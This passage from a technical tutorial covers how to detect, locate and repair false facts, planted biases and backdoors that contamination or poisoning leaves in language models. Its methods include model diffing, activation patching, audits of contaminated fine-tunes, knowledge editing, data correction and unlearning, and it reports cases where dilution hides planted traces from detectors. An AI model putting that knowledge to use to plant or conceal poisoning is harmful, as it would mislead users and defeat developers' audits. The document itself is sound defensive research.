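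Patching rescued up to 56.8% of the false preferences. The largest average gains came in layers 29 to 36 of the 3-billion-parameter model and layers 19 to 24 of the smallest one. Late patches have the advantage described above, so this result alone is weak evidence that the late layers caused the errors. Replacing three neighbouring layers did not reliably help more than replacing one, probably because copying the whole hidden state at one layer already discards what the earlier layers wrote there.

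It is harder to explain why so many errors survived. A clean state near the top of the network should restore most of the clean model's correct answers. Changes to the output matrix could have preserved some errors, and the clean model may already have given some of the false answers.

Stronger errors also responded less to patching. The correlation between an error's strength and the gain from patching was −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model and −0.58 in the smallest model. Strong errors are therefore harder to rescue, because they need a larger gain to bring ΔLL back to zero but patching tends to produce a smaller one.

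### Comparing a model before and after training

The experiments so far began with a known false answer. When nobody knows what the model learned, comparing it before and after fine-tuning (model diffing) can suggest what to look for.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that fine-tuning on one narrow subject can affect a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the original and fine-tuned models. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated

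δⱼ = average of [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original)],

where *h*ⱼ is the hidden state at the middle layer. They then interpreted δⱼ in two ways. The first was to insert it into a prompt that makes the model translate a hidden state into words. For a one-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on false baking advice, the top word was "Culinary". The second was to add a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it wrote, which made it produce text resembling its training documents.

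The team tested this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20 of them trained on false facts. A GPT-5 agent received the activation results and could ask both versions of each model five questions. It identified the general subject or behaviour for 91% of the models, but gave a largely complete description for only 30%. An agent with 50 questions but no activation results identified the general subject or behaviour for 39% and gave a largely complete description for 1%.

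These traces probably come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a network can lower its loss by making cake-related words slightly more likely everywhere. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with the original model's values. Loss rose on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested and fell on ordinary web text in two of them.

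If the same explanation is right, mixing other text into the training data should hide the traces, and it did. Adding only 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 false ones made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000 added, the agents could no longer identify the subject reliably. Models generally still learned the false facts, although a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned them less well. Ordinary chat training left almost no readable trace. Accidental contamination is usually mixed with a lot of other text, so it will probably be harder to detect than the errors in most of these test models.

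Output probabilities can reveal a more diluted signal. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate how much fine-tuning raised each token's logit at every position in ordinary text:

*D*(token) = logit(fine-tuned) − logit(original).

The method lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position and counts how often each token makes the list. It detects a token that rises from extremely unlikely to very unlikely, even if that token never appears in an answer. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every dilution tested, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to just over a third of the biases.

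Kocher and colleagues can also group tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code, one group contained baking words and another contained programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. Because this last group reflects the documents' template and not a belief, it is useful for tracing the data.

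### Features that appear after training

A crosscoder looks for changed features by training one shared set of features on the activations of both models. Each feature *i* has a direction *dᵢ* in each model, and the ratio

*Rᵢ* = |*dᵢ*(original)| / [|*dᵢ*(original)| + |*dᵢ*(fine-tuned)|]

measures where it belongs. A value near 0.5 indicates a feature that both models share, and a value near 0 indicates one found only in the fine-tuned model.

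Standard crosscoders often miss narrow changes because they learn to reconstruct as much of the activations as possible with a limited number of active features. A false fact that affects a few rare contexts accounts for little of the activations, so training uses the features for more common patterns. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) therefore adds a second goal, predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and reserves most of the features for it.

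Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with one to nine billion parameters. One had learned the false result of the Kansas abortion vote described earlier. A feature from that model responded to "Kansas", "abortion", "percent", "margin" and "turnout", and adding or removing it changed the model's output. These words describe the subject well, but they don't show which claim about the vote was false. Overall, the method performed as well as the simpler activation-difference method, but no better.

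A feature may also seem new partly because of how researchers trained the crosscoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks (2026)* reports that this training contributes to some apparent differences between models. In a toy model whose true features were known, one such difference appeared when the crosscoder had 1,024 features to represent 700 true ones, and disappeared when it had 4,096 for 450.

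When the model and the text change at the same time, a new feature may reflect only the new text. *Understanding AI from the Inside (2026)* describes a way to separate the two effects. Researchers adapt a sparse autoencoder first to the original model reading the fine-tuning text, then to the fine-tuned model reading ordinary text, and finally to the fine-tuned model reading the fine-tuning text. A feature that appears only in the last step probably came from fine-tuning.

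It is sensible to try a simpler method first, such as asking a language model to describe the differences between two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### Localize-and-Detect

Finding a difference does not show whether it is harmful. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit that tries to do both for models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the contamination it studies, the model inserts planted content whenever it performs a certain task, with no trigger word needed. One of the models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its short verses.

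They made 216 contaminated models, half from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and half from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each learned from 1,000 good examples of 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 bad examples of another task. The audit receives no training data and works as follows:

1. The original model continues 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks by up to 64 tokens each.
2. Both models read the same prompts and continuations. At each position, a program compares their next-token probabilities *p* and *q* by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(*p*‖*r*) + ½KL(*q*‖*r*), where *r* is the average of *p* and *q* and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
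3. The program ranks the tasks by average divergence and keeps the top three.
4. Both models answer prompts from those three tasks. The audit raises an alarm if a new word or phrase recurs in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never appears in the original model's.

The audit identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. In many of the models it missed, the contamination had barely worked. It found 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. It also wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, the same one in each of three runs.

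Both stages are necessary. On the Llama models, the first stage ranked the contaminated task among the top three in 73 cases but first in only 12, because good fine-tuning examples also change a model's probabilities. Checking all 141 tasks for recurring phrases without the first stage wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether access to the network's internals would help. Comparing final-layer hidden states put the right task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, and comparing the last attention layer's outputs did so for 29. Using output probabilities with the same prompts did so for 66. When the auditors also had clean models fine-tuned on the same task, the internal measures found the task in all 108 models. In a smaller check, however, the attention measure with such references ranked the task first even in models that had learned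 it from good examples, so it was detecting training on the task whether or not the examples were bad.

The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. When the researchers removed the contaminated task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Rewording the task's instructions reduced correct reports from 55 to 34. The audit looks for words that recur across many answers, so it would probably miss a false fact that comes up only when someone asks about it. Its first stage may still help with such facts if the debugger groups prompts by subject. In a test on eight models where a concept such as physics set off planted behaviour, the right concept ranked among the top three of 33 for seven of them.

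### When there is no clean model

Patching and all of these comparisons require a reference model with a compatible design, which may not be available. The developer of a fine-tuned model may not have released the original. If the false text was in the pretraining data, a version trained without it may never have existed.

The reference can sometimes be a checkpoint older than the model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues compared ten chat models trained on false facts with versions from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as it did with the closer reference. An older checkpoint can therefore be good enough to suggest a subject, but patching from one is less reliable because the model has had other training in between. A model from another developer can't serve as the reference because its hidden states represent information differently.

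Causal tracing avoids the problem by using the same network as its own reference. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example. When a network reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", it gives Seattle a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one location and calculates

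recovered share = [P(restored) − P(noised)] / [P(original) − P(noised)].

If restoring one location raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of the loss. A debugger could trace a false answer in the same way, by measuring the probability of the false answer instead of the true one. This would show where the network carries the information needed to produce the answer, but not that the answer is false.

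### Whether the location shows where to edit

Repairing a fact where the network stores it seems natural. ROME, a widely used editing method, changes the weights of one layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Its developers chose the layer partly from average causal-tracing results.

Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning on individual facts. They traced 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J answered correctly, then used ROME to edit different layers, trying to replace each fact with a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where tracing had found more information, with a correlation of −0.13.

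ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the team also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The team suggests that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, so an edit may work well in a layer that never held the fact.

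For the same reason, a successful edit is poor evidence that its location was the source of the error. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this with a 7-billion-parameter model and questions that invite common misconceptions. They started with the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads that probes had linked most closely to truthfulness. Simple edits to these heads worked much better than edits to random ones, which seemed to confirm the location. But when they searched for the best edit in each case, random sets of 16 heads often did as well. So did five of 24 randomly chosen single heads, none of which had a high probe score.

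Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that location matters if researchers look for the right mechanism and use a harder test. They argue that methods such as causal tracing tend to find the parts that turn a fact into an answer, not the earlier parts that look it up. To find the lookup stage for facts about athletes, they trained probes on each layer to predict an athlete's sport and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then changed the sport by fine-tuning only those layers, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

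Edits to the lookup layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than edits elsewhere, by more than 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. When the team changed the answer for every athlete in a sport, however, most edit locations worked about equally well.

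These findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies measured success differently. Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit changes the answer to a prompt, and edits at many locations can do that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the original answer could still be reached another way. But both teams replaced true answers with false ones, and a debugger needs to do the reverse.

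Token position also helps explain why Churina and colleagues found the clearest damage in late layers, while editing methods usually target early or middle ones. Churina and colleagues examined only the last position in the prompt, where the network produces its answer. Causal tracing often finds important information in earlier layers, at the last token of the subject's name. A network could look up a falsehood there and pass it to the final position several layers later. The late collapse would then show where the error becomes an answer, even if training had changed the earlier lookup.

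Tracing and editing results can also agree on average over many facts but disagree on single facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models (2026)* found that tracing and direct editing tests both favoured early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, including in ordinary Llama and Qwen models. This supports starting with those layers, but not using a trace to choose a different layer for each fact.

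Editing the same layer for every fact is often good enough. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer for every fact in several datasets and compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer. The single layer usually scored above 0.95 out of 1, close to the score from choosing layers individually. On a harder set of biographical facts, it scored 0.83 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.89 for individually chosen layers and 0.69 for a layer chosen by causal tracing. A debugger can find such a layer by testing edits on similar facts, or by using the paper's gradient-based estimate, which was designed to avoid those trials.

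The best layer to edit can vary widely from fact to fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing (2026)* examined how well English edits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the changes needed in Hindi. The best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no single layer was best for more than 27 of the 82 facts. But choosing the best layer for each fact helped little, reducing the average mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801.

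Nearly all this evidence concerns single facts with short answers. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers (2026)* notes that the patterns may not apply to other kinds of learning. Someone who has found a faulty procedure should therefore test possible locations on that procedure rather than assume the layers used for editing facts will work.

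## Repairing the model and checking the repair

Developers can repair a contaminated model by editing its weights, changing the training data and retraining, training the faulty model further on true data, or switching off some of its parts. Another option is machine unlearning, which uses the known bad examples to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on them.

| Repair | What the developer needs | How it usually fails |
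|---|---|---|
| Delete the bad data and retrain | The original data and enough computing power | Copies that the search missed teach the error again |
| Correct the bad data and retrain | The same, plus a true version of each bad example | The new text changes other behaviour too |
| Train further on true data | True examples about the subject | The error survives wherever the new data doesn't reach |
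| Edit selected weights | The correct answer | Tasks that depend on the fact still use the error |
| Switch off heads, neurons or weights | The location of the error | Many parts share the error, or the same parts do useful work |
| Unlearning | The bad examples | Traces of the error remain, or the model loses abilities |

Repairs that take less compute work best on narrow errors. Switching off a few attention heads in GPT-2 removed most of the harm caused by actors' names planted in its film reviews, whereas copying clean activations into Qwen2.5 corrected at most 57% of its false preferences. Editing the weights often changes the model's answer to a direct question but little else. Further training can correct only the errors that the new data covers.

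### Deleting documents or correcting them

If the developer has found all the bad data, retraining without it is the most thorough repair, because the new model never learns the error. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, models pretrained without text on dangerous biology were still noticeably worse at the subject after further training on 300 million tokens of papers about it.

Developers rarely find everything, and the documents they miss matter more after deletion than after correction. Suppose *N* documents give the same false answer to a question, *t* documents give the true one, and the developer finds a share α of the false ones. If the retrained model matches the frequencies in its data, it gives the false answer a probability of

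(1 − α)*N* / [(1 − α)*N* + *t*] after deletion, and

(1 − α)*N* / (*N* + *t*) after correction.

With 99 false documents and one true one, the results are:

| False documents found | Probability of the false answer after deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 98% | 49% |
| 80 | 95% | 19% |
| 90 | 90% | 9% |
| 99 | 0% | 0% |

When only one document is true, deleting false documents barely helps until the last few are gone, because the remaining false ones still far outnumber the true one. Correcting a false document also adds a true one, so correcting about half of them is enough to change the most probable answer. The difference between the two methods is small when true documents are already common. With 100 true and 100 false documents, and half the false ones found, deletion leaves 33% of the documents false and correction leaves 25%.

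### Rewriting influential examples

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares these two repairs and a third change, doubling the weight of chosen examples. The researchers fine-tuned four models with one to seven billion parameters on 64,000 instructions and answers. They studied whether the models declined to answer questions with no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their influence on this behaviour, then took 1,600 from each end of the ranking. They retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, each time deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing only its answers.

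Deletion and double weighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers with stock refusals worked on all four models. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined. "Helpful" examples are those that the influence function predicted would strengthen the behaviour if given more weight, and "harmful" ones are those it predicted would weaken it.

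| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Rewriting generally had a larger effect as the researchers increased the number of examples from 800 to 3,200, while deletion showed no consistent trend. Rankings from the one-billion-parameter model also worked better than random selection on the other three models. A developer may therefore be able to choose examples with a small model and repair a larger one.

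A second test examined how deleting training examples or replacing their answers affected a model's refusal of dangerous requests. The seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model initially scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a safety benchmark where higher is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly strengthened refusal lowered the score to 0.825, a smaller drop than deleting random examples caused (to 0.806). Replacing the answers in those supposedly helpful examples with promises to comply lowered it to 0.416, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.631.

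Rewriting the examples repaired the model better than deleting them in these tests, but it is weaker evidence that those examples caused the behaviour. Deletion only removes examples, while rewriting also adds 1,600 examples of the behaviour the researchers want, and these could change the model even if the old answers had taught it nothing. The study used stock sentences for the new answers, which suits refusals, but to correct a false fact, somebody has to know the truth and write it into each document.

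### When deletion changes nothing

Sometimes the model learned the behaviour before the training stage whose data the developer is cleaning. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoint on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that grew stronger during fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including EK-FAC, probes and a language-model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less.

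Refusal was the main exception, which agrees with the earlier OLMo 2 experiment on lost refusals. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the other habits. Rosser and Lee suggest that the checkpoint had already learned to act as an assistant in several ways, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings out this behavior. This explanation is unconfirmed, but it is a good reason for developers to test earlier checkpoints before cleaning the fine-tuning data.

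The same methods worked when the source of the problem was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples chosen by each method:

| Method | Bad examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
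| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge missed 163 bad examples but still removed the fault. EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than the activation method did but reduced the fault much less. The number of bad examples a method finds therefore doesn't fully measure how well it repairs the model.

### Why removing a document can leave its lesson

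A model can keep what it learned from a document after the developer removes that document's influence. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with a memorisation score:

score = P(the model gives the example's label after training with it) − P(the same after training without it).

Suppose an annotator labels one photograph of a cat "chair". A model trained on the photograph might give that label with a probability of 0.95, while a model that has never seen it would almost certainly answer "cat". The score is close to 1, and removing the photograph removes the error. But if we remove only one of the 99 documents that repeat the same falsehood, the model still learns it from the other 98. That document's score is only about 0.0001, so a method that perfectly removes its influence should leave the model almost unchanged.

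Triantafillou and colleagues call this narrower goal "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for making the model match one that never saw any example of the falsehood or behaviour. The difference matters most for faulty rules. If a network learned to drop carries from 100,000 wrong sums, removing the influence of 1,000 of them leaves the other 99,000 to support the rule.

Most unlearning algorithms come from privacy research, where the task is only to remove particular records. When developers use them to remove a falsehood, the model may stop producing the sentences in the bad examples but still make the same claim in other words.

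### Unlearning with all the bad examples

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the bad examples:

θ ← θ + α∇*L*(bad examples),

where α is now the size of the step. The loss, −ln *p*, has no upper limit, so the procedure can go on damaging the model long after the false answer has become unlikely. It also doesn't teach the model what to say instead. Suppose a model gives the false answer a probability of 0.90, the true one 0.04 and all others 0.06. If ascent lowers the false answer to 0.01 and the others grow in proportion, the true answer rises only to about 0.40, and the other wrong answers share 0.59.

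*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) limits damage to summarisation models during repair by making updates a tenth as large as in fine-tuning and testing the model on clean examples after every ten updates. If the score falls below 95% of its original value, the program restores the previous checkpoint. Summary quality fell very little, by less than 0.006 on a standard measure of word overlap.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews. No method removed every kind of poisoning tested.

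Their clearest figures concern 1,250 poisoned images, 2.5% of the training set, that lowered the classifier's accuracy in general:

| Treatment | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Further training on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which pushes the model away from its old answers on the bad data only | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
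| Gradient ascent | 10.0%, which is chance |
| Retraining without the poisoned images | 89.2% |

Further training on clean data worked almost as well as full retraining here, but it usually failed when the poisoning targeted particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simple regression models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps. They also move the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to the gradients of clean examples, so training on those examples hardly moves the weights back.

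More recent work also finds that results depend on the fault. In *MUBox* (2025), one method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 wrong labels but not when unlearning 5,000. *RESTOR* (2024) uses a harder test for language models. It trains them on false documents about facts they had answered correctly, applies unlearning, and checks whether the original answers return. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, a later paper by Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), says *RESTOR* showed that methods designed to erase knowledge can fail to restore it.

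### Unlearning with only some of the bad examples

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers find only part of the bad data. In one experiment, 500 of 50,000 training images contained a small trigger pattern and a wrong label. Retraining without the known bad images brought no improvement until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the 500. In another experiment, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and retraining helped steadily more as they found more of the errors.

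The formula for deletion suggests why. No clean image contains the trigger, so *t* is zero, and every remaining image with the trigger trains the model toward the same wrong label. In contrast, half the cats still have the right label, so each deletion slightly raises the share of cats labeled correctly.

Selective synaptic dampening did much better on the trigger. It measures how much each weight matters to the known bad examples compared with the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It removed the backdoor when the researchers had found only 10% of the bad images, but lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method and cut its average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% in its own tests.

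Dampening failed completely on the cats and dogs. In the backdoored model, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, while none reached 200 in the model with swapped labels. Goel and colleagues conclude that the backdoor depended on a few weights, while the confusion between classes depended on many. Switching off parts of a network is therefore more promising for removing a trigger than for correcting an error that affects a whole subject.

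Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, tries to handle both. It adds new neurons to the network, uses the known bad examples to remove the error from the old ones, then trains on all the data while steering the errors into the new neurons. At the end, it deletes the new neurons. The table gives averages for an image classifier with 1,000 corrupted images, across random wrong labels, swapped classes and a trigger, with 10% to 100% of the bad images known:

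| Method | Correct answers on the corrupted images | Correct answers on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's low average comes mainly from errors without a common pattern, which it was not designed for. REM's result shows that a repair can beat retraining when much of the bad data is still in the training set. But Schoepf and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so developers of language models can't yet count on the same gain.

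### Why small networks change the choice

Unlearning exists mainly because retraining is expensive, and for small networks it often isn't. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with *P* parameters therefore needs about 6 × *P* × 20*P* = 120*P*² operations. On one graphics processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, this gives:

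| Parameters | Time for one pretraining run |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 50 minutes |
| 1 billion | 3.5 days |
| 7 billion | 170 days |

Many developers train small models on much more text than this, which raises the training time in proportion. Even so, a developer with a 100-million-parameter model could compare four runs on the full data, four without a suspect group and four without a random group in about ten hours. Retraining a larger model is still practical if the error entered during fine-tuning, because the developer can start again from the checkpoint saved before fine-tuning.

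Comparing models retrained without the suspect data (counterfactual retraining) with models retrained without randomly chosen data also tests whether the suspect data caused the error. If the error persists without the suspect data, that data may still have helped cause it, because other documents may be enough to teach the error. A developer can delete the suspect documents for this test, then correct them and retrain to produce the model that people will use.

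### Checking the repair

The checks use the questions and answers that the developer saved before the repair.

1. **Use a random control.** Apply the same treatment to an equally large random group from the same source. In Rosser and Lee's experiment with financial advice, random removal alone reduced harmful answers by a quarter.

2. **Train with several seeds.** One of Rosser and Lee's runs seemed to have removed a habit of citing ethical theories, but that model had barely learned to act as an assistant at all. With four targeted and four random removals, the chance that all four targeted runs would have the lowest error rates by luck is 1 in 70. With two of each, it is 1 in 6.

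3. **Change the questions.** Repeat the paraphrased questions and indirect tasks from the questioning protocol. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of the removed examples more often than retrained models did, so the exact training examples make too easy a test.

4. **Challenge the corrected answer.** Repeat the protocol's critique and debate tests, this time arguing for the old falsehood. Give a clean model the same arguments, since it may give in too. If the repaired model returns to the error more readily, the repair is probably incomplete.

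5. **Look for lost abilities.** Test nearby facts, general skills and the opposite fault. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, rewriting answers to strengthen safety cut one model's score for handling harmless requests from 0.516 to as low as 0.252. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36% in another model, but rewriting random examples had much the same effect, so the choice of examples was not to blame.

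### When only the direct question improves

Suppose a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The developer first edits its weights. As a separate repair, they delete every document that gives 450°F for cakes and retrain. They ask each question 20 times and count the answers that follow from the error (the figures are invented):

| Question | True answer | Answer based on the error | Before repair | After the edit | After deletion and retraining |
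|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What temperature does a cake bake at? | 350°F | 450°F | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| The same question in Spanish | 350°F | 450°F | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| What should a fan oven be set to, if it needs 25°F less? | 325°F | 425°F | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| By how many degrees must an oven at 70°F warm up for a cake? | 280°F | 380°F | 17 | 14 | 1 |

Someone who asked only the direct question would approve both repairs, but after the edit the model still uses the error in both calculations. Few documents are likely to mention an oven warming up by 380°F, so the model is probably calculating that figure from 450°F, even though it no longer states that temperature.

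The retrained model gets the warm-up question right but often still gives 425°F for a fan oven. If retraining had left the general error that cakes bake at 450°F, the model should have failed both calculations. More likely, some documents give 425°F for cakes in fan ovens without mentioning 450°F, so the search missed them. The developer should check that a clean model answers 325°F for the fan oven, search for 425°F, correct those documents and retrain.
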